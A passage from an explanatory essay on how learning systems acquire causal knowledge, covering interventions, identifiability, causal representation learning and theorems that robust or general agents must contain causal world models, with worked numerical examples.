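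The researchers could also ask an expert what to do in selected situations. This worked for Hopper and another simple control task but not for Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is not quite the same as scoring well. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied only the state in which each run began and used the results to decide which inputs to hide. They needed neither scores nor an expert to consult.

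These successes are modest. De Haan and colleagues tested their repair in fairly simple simulations to which they had deliberately added the misleading input, and it worked less well when the inputs mixed causes with irrelevant information. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the problem still affects robots, including ones that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. Researchers have found fixes for particular cases but haven't shown that any of these fixes works in the others. Some researchers blame the change in conditions when the system takes over from the expert, rather than a confusion about causes. The two explanations are compatible. The brake light stops being a useful guide because the system is now doing the braking.

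### Choosing at random

The simplest way to stop hidden causes from influencing a machine's choices is to make some of the choices at random. Reinforcement learning systems often do this anyway, to find out whether an action they rarely take would earn more reward.

In another version of the example with the robot and the lamp, the button does nothing. It is dusk on half of all occasions, and a timer lights the lamp on 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. The robot usually presses the button at dusk and leaves it alone otherwise, but on one occasion in five it tosses a coin to decide. Over all occasions, the lamp is lit 82 per cent of the time when the robot presses and 18 per cent when it doesn't, so the button seems to work. When the robot tosses a coin, the lamp is lit half the time whether it presses or not.

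If the robot has kept its sensor readings, it can also use the rest of its data, by comparing dusks when it pressed with dusks when it didn't. The lamp is lit 90 per cent of the time in both cases. The robot can make this comparison only because it sometimes followed a coin flip instead of its usual rule, under which it would have pressed every time at dusk.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Given that text, their choices are independent of everything else. A model that keeps the whole text is therefore unlike the gamblers, because no hidden factor influences its choices. It can still make the mistake with the boxes if it treats its own random choice as if an expert had made it.

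Random choice isn't enough if the machine is wrong about what it did. As Milburn and Shrapnel point out, a machine's memory may record an action that its actuator failed to carry out. Suppose a lamp is lit 90 per cent of the time when a robot presses a button and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If the robot misses the button on a fifth of its attempts, the lamp will be lit after only 74 per cent of attempts. The robot has correctly measured the effect of trying to press the button as 64 percentage points, but the effect of pressing it is 80.

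### Which actions change only one thing?

Standard causal models don't say which physical movements count as an intervention on a given variable. A scientist can usually tell, but a robot that knows only its motor commands can't. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, tries to supply a criterion. He treats an action a as a function, do(a), that takes any state of the world to the state that results from performing the action. Afterwards a process runs by itself and produces an outcome:

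outcome of a = process(do(a)(state))

His example is a robot arm with a set of dominoes. The robot can arrange them, put a barrier between two of them, or choose which one to push. The process is pushing the chosen domino and waiting for everything to settle. The variables are the final positions of the individual dominoes.

Cohen calls a rule a mechanism if it still holds under many further actions. In a row of four dominoes with the push at domino 1, one could predict that domino 4 will fall if domino 1 does. This rule fails if the robot puts a barrier between dominoes 2 and 3, but the rule that domino 4 falls if domino 3 does still holds. The second rule would also hold if the robot took away domino 1 or pushed domino 2 instead.

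An action is a surgical intervention if it replaces exactly one mechanism with a new one. The barrier does this. Domino 3 used to fall whenever domino 2 did, and now it stays up whatever domino 2 does, but domino 2 still depends on domino 1, and domino 4 on domino 3. Bumping the table would not be surgical, because it could knock over several dominoes at once.

Cohen also notes that surgical interventions follow two patterns in standard causal models. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, while a second intervention on the same variable replaces the first. For example, it makes no difference which of two barriers the robot places first, but if it chooses one domino to push and then another, only the later choice counts. A robot could check for these patterns by trying its actions in different orders, without already knowing what each one affects. Actions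 that fail the check are not surgical, though some that pass may not be either.

Setting a barometer's needle low whatever the weather gives the needle a constant value, as a standard intervention does. If a machine instead sets the needle to match the pressure, the needle still depends on the pressure, but through a different mechanism.

Cohen also gives an exact meaning to the idea that a robot's model is grounded in the world. Let d be the function that turns a real state into the robot's simplified description of it. Then for every action a,

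d(do_world(a)(state)) = do_model(a)(d(state))

The robot must get the same description whether it acts and then observes the result, or observes first and then computes the result with its model. The model must also correctly predict the outcome of the process from the description alone. In the earlier heart disease example, a model containing only total cholesterol fails this second requirement, so the robot would have to describe LDL and HDL separately. Two drugs that raise total cholesterol in different ways are then two different actions on the underlying state, and neither needs to be singled out as the real intervention on the total.

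Cohen's account does not explain causation in non-causal terms, since the function do(a) already specifies what would happen if the robot acted in any possible state. Cohen also offers no method for learning such functions and no experiment with a real robot. A robot never observes the whole function, because it acts in one state at a time and can't go back to try something else. It therefore has to compare occasions when it performed the action with occasions when it didn't.

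That comparison depends on why the robot acted when it did, which Cohen's criterion leaves out. Playing M1 meets his criterion because it determines which machine the gambler plays, regardless of the gambler's state. The gambler's results are misleading because of when gamblers choose to play M1. Conversely, a robot might toss a fair coin to decide when to place a barrier, but bump the table whenever it places one. It would correctly learn that placing the barrier knocks dominoes over, and would be wrong only if it concluded that the barrier itself knocks them over.

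## What can interventions reveal that observation cannot?

Hidden influences can spoil a learner's experiments, as they did for the gamblers in the casino. A learner that only watches has a different problem, because it may be unable to tell which of two models is right. The two models of the barometer fitted the same records but predicted different numbers of storms after somebody pushed the needle down.

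### Models that fit the same records

Suppose that someone records two quantities, X and Y, for a large number of people. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Perhaps X causes Y:

X = U

Y = 0.8X + V

Here U and V are independent random influences that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with means of 0 and variances of 1 and 0.36. The variance of Y is then 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the correlation is 0.8, as in the records. But perhaps Y causes X:

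Y = U

X = 0.8Y + V

This model gives the same means, variances and correlation. In models of this kind, those figures fix the probability of every combination of values, so the two models make identical predictions about anything an observer could record.

Suppose an experimenter sets X to 1. If X causes Y, the mean of Y becomes 0.8. If Y causes X, the intervention replaces the equation for X but does not affect Y, so the mean of Y stays at 0. After thirty trials, the average of Y would very probably be above 0.5 in the first case and below it in the second.

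This experiment doesn't fully determine the causal structure. A hidden confounder that affects X and Y equally could also produce a correlation of 0.8, and setting X would then have no effect on Y.

| Model | Correlation in the records | Mean of Y under do(X = 1) | Mean of X under do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A confounder causes both | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

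Someone who has observed X and Y but experimented only on X still can't tell whether Y causes X or a confounder causes both. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Modulation Models* that models with the same predictions for every condition in the data may differ in their predictions for other conditions.

Observation reveals more when there are more variables. A flat battery and an empty tank each stop a car from starting, and across all cars the two are uncorrelated. But among cars that won't start, those with a good battery are more likely to have an empty tank. If these three variables have no hidden common causes, this pattern ordinarily means that the battery and the tank affect whether the car starts, rather than the reverse.

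Other graphs can't be separated in this way. Barometer ← pressure → storm and barometer → pressure → storm both imply that the barometer and the storm are correlated overall but not among days with the same pressure. Researchers call such graphs Markov equivalent. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) note in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* that without interventions or assumptions about the model, a learner can at best narrow the possibilities to a set of equivalent graphs.

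In the worst case, a learner needs d − 1 interventions to identify the full causal graph over d observed variables, if there are no hidden confounders and each intervention targets one variable. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) take this result from earlier work and extend it to variables that the learner can't observe directly in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*.

### When watching is enough

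The models of X and Y were impossible to tell apart partly because the noise was normal. Suppose instead that X is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and V is equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.6. If X causes Y as before, the variances and the correlation don't change, but Y now has only four possible values.

| X | V | Y = 0.8X + V | X − 0.8Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.12 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
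| −1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.84 |
| −1 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.12 |

If Y caused X through the equation X = 0.8Y + noise, the last column would contain the noise. But its size is 0.12 when Y is far from zero and 0.84 when Y is close to zero, so it depends on Y and can't be an independent influence on X. A learner that assumes a linear relation, independent noise and no confounder can therefore conclude from the records alone that X causes Y.

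The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If the relation can be nonlinear, Y could cause X by a rule that fits the records perfectly: X is 1 when Y is positive and −1 when Y is negative. However, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, cite earlier proofs that a nonlinear relation can also reveal the direction of causation, even when the noise is normal, provided that the noise simply adds to the effect.

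Records from several places or times can help too. Suppose the noise is normal again, and X has a variance of 4 in a second town but everything else is the same. In both towns, an extra unit of X goes with an extra 0.8 units of Y on average. An extra unit of Y goes with an extra 0.8 units of X in the first town and about 1.10 in the second. If Y caused X, the towns would have to differ both in how Y varies and in how X depends on Y. A learner that assumes they differ in only one mechanism should conclude that X causes Y.

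Janzing and Garrido Mejia built a similar idea into their definition of causal direction. But nobody needs to have acted here, because whatever made X vary more in the second town had the same effect on the records as the kind of soft intervention Woodward now allows.

Time order is a third kind of help. If causes always precede their effects and the learner knows when it measured each variable, it only has to find out which earlier variables make a difference to which later ones. A barometer falls before a storm, so the storm can't have caused the fall, but the order doesn't show whether the fall caused the storm or a drop in air pressure caused both. A learner that relies on time order must therefore also assume that it has measured all the common causes.

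### Finding the variables

So far the learner has known what the variables are. A robot with a camera receives thousands of pixels, and the brightness of one pixel is rarely a useful cause of anything. The robot needs to find variables such as the positions of switches and the states of lamps. Researchers call this task causal representation learning. They suppose that some latent causal variables, Z, affect one another and then produce an image through an unknown "mixing function":

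image = g(Z)

The learner sees only the images and has to recover both Z and the causal graph. Researchers ask whether the model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would be enough to recover both.

Some ambiguity is harmless, such as whether a learner measures temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, or the order in which it lists its variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a common standard that requires each learned variable to be a reversible function of exactly one true variable. A weaker standard lets the learner recover variables in groups, without separating those within a group.

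Without further assumptions, observation alone doesn't meet the stricter standard. Suppose that a program draws a spot using two independent, normally distributed numbers, p for its position and b for its brightness, both with a variance of 1. A rival program starts with two other numbers of the same kind, u and v, and calculates

p = (u + v)/√2

b = (u − v)/√2

before drawing the spot. The resulting p and b are again independent and normal with a variance of 1, so the two programs produce every picture equally often. In the rival program, however, changing u alters both the position and the brightness. A learner that separates position from brightness has found the first program's variables but not the second's, and it can't find out from the pictures which program drew them.

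Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. Any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density has infinitely many rival sets with the same distribution, in which each variable depends on all the originals. The proof covers only independent variables, though they expect it to extend to dependent ones.

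The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of pictures, but a method biased towards the right kind of model might still work for the pictures people actually take. Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing biases were good enough by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, six settings for each and fifty random starts. The settings and the random start seemed to matter more than the method. Some models did well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without already knowing the true variables.

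Causal relations between latent variables are also hard to identify from observation, because a model in which the variables are unrelated may fit the data just as well. Squires and colleagues give an example with two latent variables and two measurements, where e1 and e2 are independent noise terms, each with a variance of 1.

| | Z2 affects Z1 | Z1 and Z2 are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variables | Z2 = e2, Z1 = e1 − Z2 | Z2 = e2, Z1 = e1 |
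| First measurement | X1 = 2 × Z2 − 2 × Z1 | X1 = 4 × Z2 − 2 × Z1 |
| Second measurement | X2 = 2 × Z1 − Z2 | X2 = 2 × Z1 − 3 × Z2 |

Substituting for Z1 and Z2 gives X1 = 4 × e2 − 2 × e1 and X2 = 2 × e1 − 3 × e2 in both models. An intervention that makes Z2 less variable doesn't distinguish the models either, since it changes only e2. But replacing Z1 with a fresh random number, also with a variance of 1, does distinguish them. The variance of X1 falls from 20 to 8 if Z2 had been affecting Z1, and stays at 20 if the two were unrelated.

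### How many interventions?

Squires and colleagues prove that, for linear models of this kind, observational data and one perfect intervention on each latent variable are enough to recover the variables and the graph. They assume that the latent variables affect one another linearly, that the measurements are linear mixtures of the latent variables, and that there are at least as many measurements as latent variables. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from all its causes but may leave it random. In the worst case, every latent variable needs an intervention, because rival models can remain if even one lacks it.

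The method uses the covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together. It inverts this matrix for each condition and subtracts the observational inverse from the interventional one. The rows of the difference are all multiples of a single row exactly when the intervention affected a variable with no latent causes. The learner can therefore find the variables with no latent causes, account for them, look for variables that depend only on them, and continue down the graph.

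The learner doesn't need to be told which variable each intervention affected. It can even work out which set of records is observational, but it must be told which records belong to the same set. The logbook that mixed untouched barometer readings with unmarked interventions would not meet this requirement.

Soft interventions reveal less in this setting. They show which variables lie upstream of which, but a learner couldn't tell the chain A → B → C from the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C. According to *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024), if the noise isn't normally distributed, one perfect intervention per latent variable is enough even when the latent variables outnumber the measurements. Variances and covariances alone would not be enough in that case.

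Intervening on one variable at a time takes a thousand experiments if there are a thousand variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that the number of experiments can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of variables if each intervention affects several variables at once. For every pair of variables, one experiment must affect the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse.

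Six experiments are enough to do this for twenty variables. There are twenty ways to choose three experiments out of six, so one can give each variable a different set of three and intervene on it only in those. Thirteen experiments are enough for a thousand variables. No method can beat logarithmic growth in general, because that growth is necessary even when the learner can see all the variables and knows the targets.

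Lee and colleagues consider a learner that knows neither. Their proof still assumes that both the causal effects and the mixing are linear, and requires observational data from two settings, with the noise in each variable changing by a different proportion between them. Unlike most results in the field, it also bounds the learner's errors when data is limited.

Linear mixing is implausible for photographs. Ng and colleagues allow almost any smooth, reversible mixing function. Their interventions can be soft or perfect and can target one variable or several, and the learner doesn't need to know which. If the latent variables follow certain nonlinear models, the learner can recover the whole graph. It can also recover each variable, though a variable may stay mixed with one of its causes if that cause also directly affects everything the variable affects.

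In exchange, the learner needs data from many sufficiently different environments. For two latent variables, one of which causes the other, the stated conditions require eight environments, whereas Squires and colleagues need three sets of records.

Such environments don't have to come from experiments. In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) consider linear models with non-Gaussian noise. They recover the graph, with the same remaining ambiguity about the variables, from as many environments as there are latent variables. Each variable's dependence on its causes has to vary enough across environments, but the variation can have any source.

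### Before-and-after pairs and recorded actions

A learner can infer more from pairs of records of the same case before and after an intervention. Suppose that X causes Y and that V stays the same for a given person. An intervention that changes X also changes Y, by exactly 0.8 times as much, but an intervention on Y leaves X unchanged. The learner will therefore find pairs in which both quantities change and pairs in which only Y changes, but never a pair in which only X changes. It can infer the direction of causation from this pattern without knowing which quantity each intervention targeted.

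*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for pairs of images taken before and after an intervention. Each intervention must be perfect and affect at most one variable, every variable must be targeted at some point, and all other random influences must stay the same within a pair. The pairs then fall into groups, one for each target, and any other set of variables that fits the data must give the same groups. The sets can therefore differ only in the order and scale of their variables, which is harmless. For example, a row of dominoes could be described by whether each domino is standing, counting from the front, or by whether each has fallen, counting from the back.

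Brehmer and colleagues state that the learner doesn't need to control the interventions, and that video of another agent might supply roughly the right data. They tested their method on simulated images of a robot arm operating light switches that affect one another, and it recovered the variables and the causal graph.

The requirement about random influences is hard to meet. Clouds move between two frames of a video, and biologists can't usually sequence a cell before and after treating it, because sequencing destroys the cell. Squires and colleagues avoid pairs for similar reasons. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) sorts methods by Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates facts about what happens, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in the same case if things had been different. Brehmer's pairs in effect supply facts of the last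 kind.

An agent's record of its own actions can take the place of perfectly matched pairs. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) gives a learner a sequence of images and a record of what the agent did at each step, such as where it clicked in a picture of a kitchen. The data don't label which objects each action affected. The method assumes that each variable behaves one way when the agent interacts with it and another way when the agent doesn't.

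This assumption excludes the mixtures that caused trouble for observation. Suppose that touching either of two lamps raises its average brightness from 0 to 1, and that an action can touch neither lamp, one of them or both. Each lamp then has two possible averages. The sum of their brightnesses has three possible averages (0, 1 and 2), so it can't be one of the learner's variables.

The theorem also requires that no two variables always respond to the same actions, and that the effects of the actions vary enough. A few different actions can often meet the first requirement, and five are enough for nine variables.

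Lippe and colleagues tested the method in simulated environments. They scored how well each learned variable predicted the true variable it matched, with 1 as a perfect score. In an environment where a three-fingered robot touched a cube and other objects, the method scored 0.97, while the best of three rival methods scored 0.32. In a kitchen with 18 variables, including the states of a stove and a microwave, it scored 0.96, against 0.63 for the best rival. The method had difficulty separating an egg from a plate, probably because the agent could pick up only one of them at a time.

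The model could also combine its variables in new ways. In the simulated kitchen, the egg cooked as soon as the stove came on. By changing only the variables for the stove and the microwave, the researchers made the model draw a raw egg in a pan on a lit stove, a combination that was not in its training data.

A program generated the kitchen data by choosing actions at random, and the model learned from the finished recordings. Training required a record of the actions, but the model would have learned the same things from the same recordings if someone else had taken those actions.

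### Failures in practice

Most of these successes come from simulations that suit the methods. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests methods on a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. Five settings produce each image: the red, green and blue brightness of the light and the angles of the two filters. A computer chose the settings according to a known causal graph, so the researchers could check whether a method recovered them.

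They tried methods of three kinds, and none consistently recovered the settings:

- A method that learns from separate interventions on each variable received 10,000 images from each of six conditions. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, it scored 0.285 with real images and 0.891 with images from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel. With real images, it also produced very different graphs each time it ran.
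- A method that looks for what several kinds of measurement have in common recovered the colours but not the angles. It failed on the angles even though one of its inputs was an almost perfect reading of the angle.
- A method called CITRIS, an earlier design by some of the researchers behind BISCUIT, knew which setting had changed at every step. It scored 0.092 with real images and 0.120 with simulated ones, again out of 1.

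Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise explains the first failure. The method assumes that the same settings always give the same image, but the light flickers and the camera makes small errors. The other methods did about as badly on simulated images as on real ones, so noise can't fully explain their failures. An ordinary network trained with the right answers could read both colours and angles from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

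The test examines only how settings turn into images, not whether the methods' assumptions about causes hold in nature. It also left out BISCUIT, and a different network design might have done better. Still, the tunnel is much simpler than a kitchen, and a lack of interventions doesn't explain why the first and third methods failed. Identifiability guarantees that only the right answer fits unlimited data, not that training will find it. Li and colleagues likewise found, on the CausalVerse benchmark, that the benefit of building causal constraints into a model depends strongly on the task used to train it.

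A network trained in the ordinary way can also learn little from the interventions in its training data. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained a network to read two quantities, A and B, from the position of a point. B was easier to read, and in the observational data it always equalled A. Of the 40,000 training examples, 400 came from interventions that set B at random. The network identified A correctly 99.97 per cent of the time in observational data but only 58.56 per cent of the time after interventions on B, apparently because it had learned to read B and report it as A.

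Giving the interventional examples as much weight as the rest raised the second figure to 68.65 per cent and lowered the first to 93.24 per cent. The researchers made better use of the interventions by training the network to keep its representations of A and B independent whenever someone had set B, because such an intervention breaks the link between them.

### Who has to intervene?

The theorems differ in what they require of the data and of the learner, but they have one thing in common.

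| Result | What the data must contain | What the learner must know about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Observations and a perfect intervention on each latent variable | Which records come from the same condition |
| Lee and colleagues | Observations and a few interventions on many variables at once | Which records come from the same condition |
| Ng and colleagues | Many sufficiently different environments | Which records come from the same environment |
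| Brehmer and colleagues | Images before and after an intervention on each variable | Which images form a pair |
| Lippe and colleagues | Sequences of images in which an agent acts | What the agent did at each step |

None of them requires the learner to have made the interventions. Squires and colleagues, for example, applied their method to 90,000 lung cancer cells into which biologists had introduced mutated versions of a gene. They treated ten of the mutations as interventions, and the algorithm had no part in choosing them.

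These results support a qualified version of the evidence claim, that interventions can settle questions observation leaves open, although strong enough assumptions sometimes settle them too. The results don't support the acquisition claim, because records of others' interventions would serve the learner as well as interventions of its own.

A learner that acts has some practical advantages. It can keep the exact log of actions that BISCUIT needs, and it can fill gaps in its data. In the example with Z1 and Z2, a learner whose records include interventions only on Z2 will never find out whether Z2 affects Z1, however many it collects. A learner that could act couldn't yet aim at Z1, because it wouldn't know what Z1 was, but it could try new actions until the results fitted only one of the models. It could also ask somebody else to try them.

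## Must a capable agent have learned a causal model?

A learner's data limit what it can find out about causes. One can also start with an agent that already acts well and work out what it must have learned. If correlations and rules of thumb were enough to act well in every situation, an agent would not need a causal model.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment if it copes well with a wide enough range of changes to that environment. This result is more definite than a theorem Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, which people often take to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt object that the earlier theorem shows much less, because even a trivial controller could satisfy it.

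### A forecaster in altered weather

Suppose a forecaster predicts every morning whether there will be a storm, normally after looking at a barometer. She scores one point if she is right and none if she is wrong. Richens and Everitt study decision tasks of this kind, which have a decision (here, the forecast), a utility (the score) and environment variables (the pressure, the barometer and the storm). The forecaster's policy is her rule for choosing a forecast given what she can see.

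Richens and Everitt then consider changes to the environment that they call local interventions. These replace a variable's value v with f(v), where the rule f doesn't depend on the other variables. Setting the needle low and swapping high and low readings are both local interventions. A variable with two values allows four such rules: leaving it alone, setting it high, setting it low, or swapping the values. Three such variables therefore allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The theorem also covers every mixture of these, in which the intervention is chosen at random with known probabilities.

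The agent knows which change has occurred and must respond without further practice. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to judge at once which patients are at risk, and can't try out random decisions first.

An agent's regret is the best achievable expected utility minus the agent's own. When somebody sets the needle low, a storm comes with probability 0.31, so the best forecast is "no storm", which is right 69 per cent of the time. A forecaster who trusted the needle as usual would forecast a storm and be right 31 per cent of the time, so their regret would be 0.38. The theorem applies to agents whose regret stays below some bound δ after every local intervention and every mixture of such interventions.

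### Reading the model off the agent's choices

A single forecast reveals only whether a storm is more likely than not. Mixtures reveal the exact probability. Suppose that somebody sets the needle low with probability q, and otherwise creates a storm directly. Then

P(storm) = 0.31q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.69q

When q is small, the best forecast is "storm". It switches to "no storm" when the probability of a storm falls to 0.5, at a q of about 0.725. An observer who knows how the forecaster scores points, but nothing about the weather, can vary q until the forecast switches and then calculate that P(storm | do(needle low)) is 1 − 0.5/0.725, or about 0.31.

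If the forecast for an intervention is already "storm", the observer mixes it with forced fair weather instead. An ideal forecaster would switch at these points:

| Intervention | Forecast without mixing | Mixed with | Value of q at the switch | Probability of a storm this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the needle low | No storm | Forced storm | 0.725 | 0.31 |
| Set the needle high | No storm | Forced storm | 0.725 | 0.31 |
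| Make the pressure low | Storm | Forced fair weather | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Make the pressure normal | No storm | Forced storm | 0.556 | 0.1 |

The observer has learned from the forecasts alone that moving the barometer's needle does not affect the probability of a storm, but changing the pressure does.

The full proof separates direct causes from indirect ones by holding all other variables fixed. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes. It also recovers how the barometer depends on the pressure, because this affects how much a forecaster who can see the barometer should rely on it.

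For an agent with no regret, the switching points determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. This holds in almost all environments. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable changing how much an outcome varies without changing its average. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the probabilities are at most roughly proportional to that regret, and the observer may miss some weak causal influences. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

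They tested the extraction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which could influence the other. The algorithm's only input was an agent's choices between two options. When the permitted regret was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the options, the algorithm still found the right causal structure about 90 per cent of the time. Each simulated agent was a program that calculated the best choice but picked at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted regret. The experiment shows that one can extract a model from an imperfect agent, but not that any trained system has such a model.

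### How much the theorem assumes

The forecaster never affects the weather. Likewise, the agent's decision in the theorem doesn't affect the environment variables that matter to its utility, and changes to them come from elsewhere. The proof starts from a finished policy and doesn't depend on how the agent acquired it. The forecaster might have experimented with barometers for years or only read about other people's experiments. The theorem is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that an agent needs to intervene itself.

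It does connect good performance with identifiability. If an agent's records fit two causal models that predict different effects for an intervention, as the records of X and Y did earlier, training on those records alone cannot guarantee good decisions after that intervention.

The theorem does to some extent assume its conclusion, since an agent that responds well to every intervention must already know a lot about interventions. But good decisions depend only on which option has the higher expected utility, so it isn't obvious that they would reveal how hidden variables influence one another.

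The more serious difficulty is that probably no real agent is so robust. *Causality in the human niche* points out that people often learn incomplete and approximate causal models, which may still be good enough to guide their actions. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to have a less complete model, though their theorem doesn't establish how much less complete.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises another objection, that the theorem's agent receives the intervention directly as an input, whereas real agents have to find out through their senses what has changed. Richens and Everitt point out in their paper that knowing what has changed makes the task easier, so an agent that does well without being told needs at least as much causal knowledge. The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds for agents that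 have to discover the changes themselves, but they are even less likely to meet its conditions.

### Agents whose decisions affect the world

In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) observes that the original theorem covers very few real tasks, because most agents affect their surroundings. A factory robot moves objects, and a driverless car changes the traffic around it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that the result also holds for agents that affect their surroundings.

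Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), explains the method. In one example, a system controls a lawn sprinkler. It is given the month but not whether it will rain, and it is rewarded for wet grass but penalized for running the sprinkler.

Suppose that wet grass adds 1 to the system's utility, running the sprinkler subtracts 0.3, and the sprinkler and rain each always wet the grass. Running the sprinkler then yields 0.7 for certain, while leaving it off yields the probability of rain, so the system should run the sprinkler whenever that probability is below 0.7. Suppose also that it rains on 20 per cent of days in July, and that somebody leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise makes it rain. The probability of rain is then 1 − 0.8q, so the best decision switches when q is 0.375. An observer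 can use the value of q at which the decision switches to calculate the 20 per cent.

The observer had to know how the sprinkler affects the grass, and the general method in the workshop paper has the same requirement. Whoever extracts the model must already know which variables the agent's decision directly affects, and how those variables depend on the decision and on their other causes. The method then recovers the rest of the causal graph. The direct effects of the agent's own acts, which an agency theory would start from, must therefore be given in advance. A successful extraction doesn't show that the agent learned these effects by acting, or that it learned the other relations from them.

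The workshop paper covers only agents that always make the best decision. Ceriscioli's later paper leaves open how the way an agent learns affects the causal knowledge it acquires.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. Their agent acts repeatedly, and its actions change the state of the environment. They define a world model as an estimate of each transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

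A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen, then cleaning it, then returning to the charger. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The theorem applies only if the agent can see the whole state and every state can eventually lead to every other. The second condition excludes irreversible events, such as breaking an egg.

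The proof again relies on the points where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot can throw a ball at a basket and fetch it again, and each throw goes in with probability 0.7. The robot must choose between two goals for ten throws, scoring at most r times or scoring more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of them. The chance of scoring at most six times is 0.35, and the chance of scoring at most seven times is 0.62. An ideal robot will therefore choose "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. From the switch at 7 out of 10, we can infer that the probability is roughly 0.7. Goals with more throws would give a more precise estimate.

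Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate that one can extract from the agent's policy. For n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5, the failure rate δ is 0.2 and the depth n is 11, the bound is √(0.5/8), or 0.25. The true value could be anywhere within 0.25 of the estimate, so the estimate is not very informative. At a depth of 101, the bound falls to √(0.5/80), or about 0.08. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one has a failure rate of 0.9, but at a depth of 1,001 its bound is still about 0.07. For a rare event, with P at 0.01, δ at 0.2 and n at 101, the bound is about 0.016, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and know almost nothing about some rare transitions.

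Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random actions, using longer records to produce more capable agents. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the extracted models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had mastered.

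A second theorem concerns agents whose only goals must be achieved in the next step. Even if such an agent acts optimally, its policy places no limits on the transition probabilities. A robot that wants to score with its next throw needs to know that throwing from nearby works better than throwing from far away, but this is true whether the success rates are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

By the standard of an agency theory, an agent may have some causal knowledge without having a world model from which probabilities can be extracted. For A to be a cause of B, Menzies and Price's definition requires only that P_A(B), the probability of B when an agent brings about A, be larger than P_not-A(B). A robot's preference for throwing from nearby reflects a comparison of this kind, even though nobody could extract the two probabilities from the robot.

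The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the robot's two goals would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, so at a failure rate of one half its choices might reveal nothing. The bound is also weaker, at about 0.13 instead of 0.08 in the case with P at 0.5, a failure rate of 0.2 and a depth of 101.

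### Is predicting one's own effects enough?

An agent with a perfect world model of this kind may still not know how the things around it affect one another. Suppose a robot can change two lamps only by pressing a button that resets them both. After each press, each lamp is on half the time, and the two match 90 per cent of the time. The robot can learn these probabilities exactly and use them to pursue any goal, such as getting both lamps on and then both off.

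Suppose somebody holds the first lamp on while the robot presses the button. The second lamp will come on with probability 0.9 if the first lamp controls it, but 0.5 if it controls the first. The robot can't tell from what it has learned which probability is right, because both arrangements produce the same results when nobody interferes.

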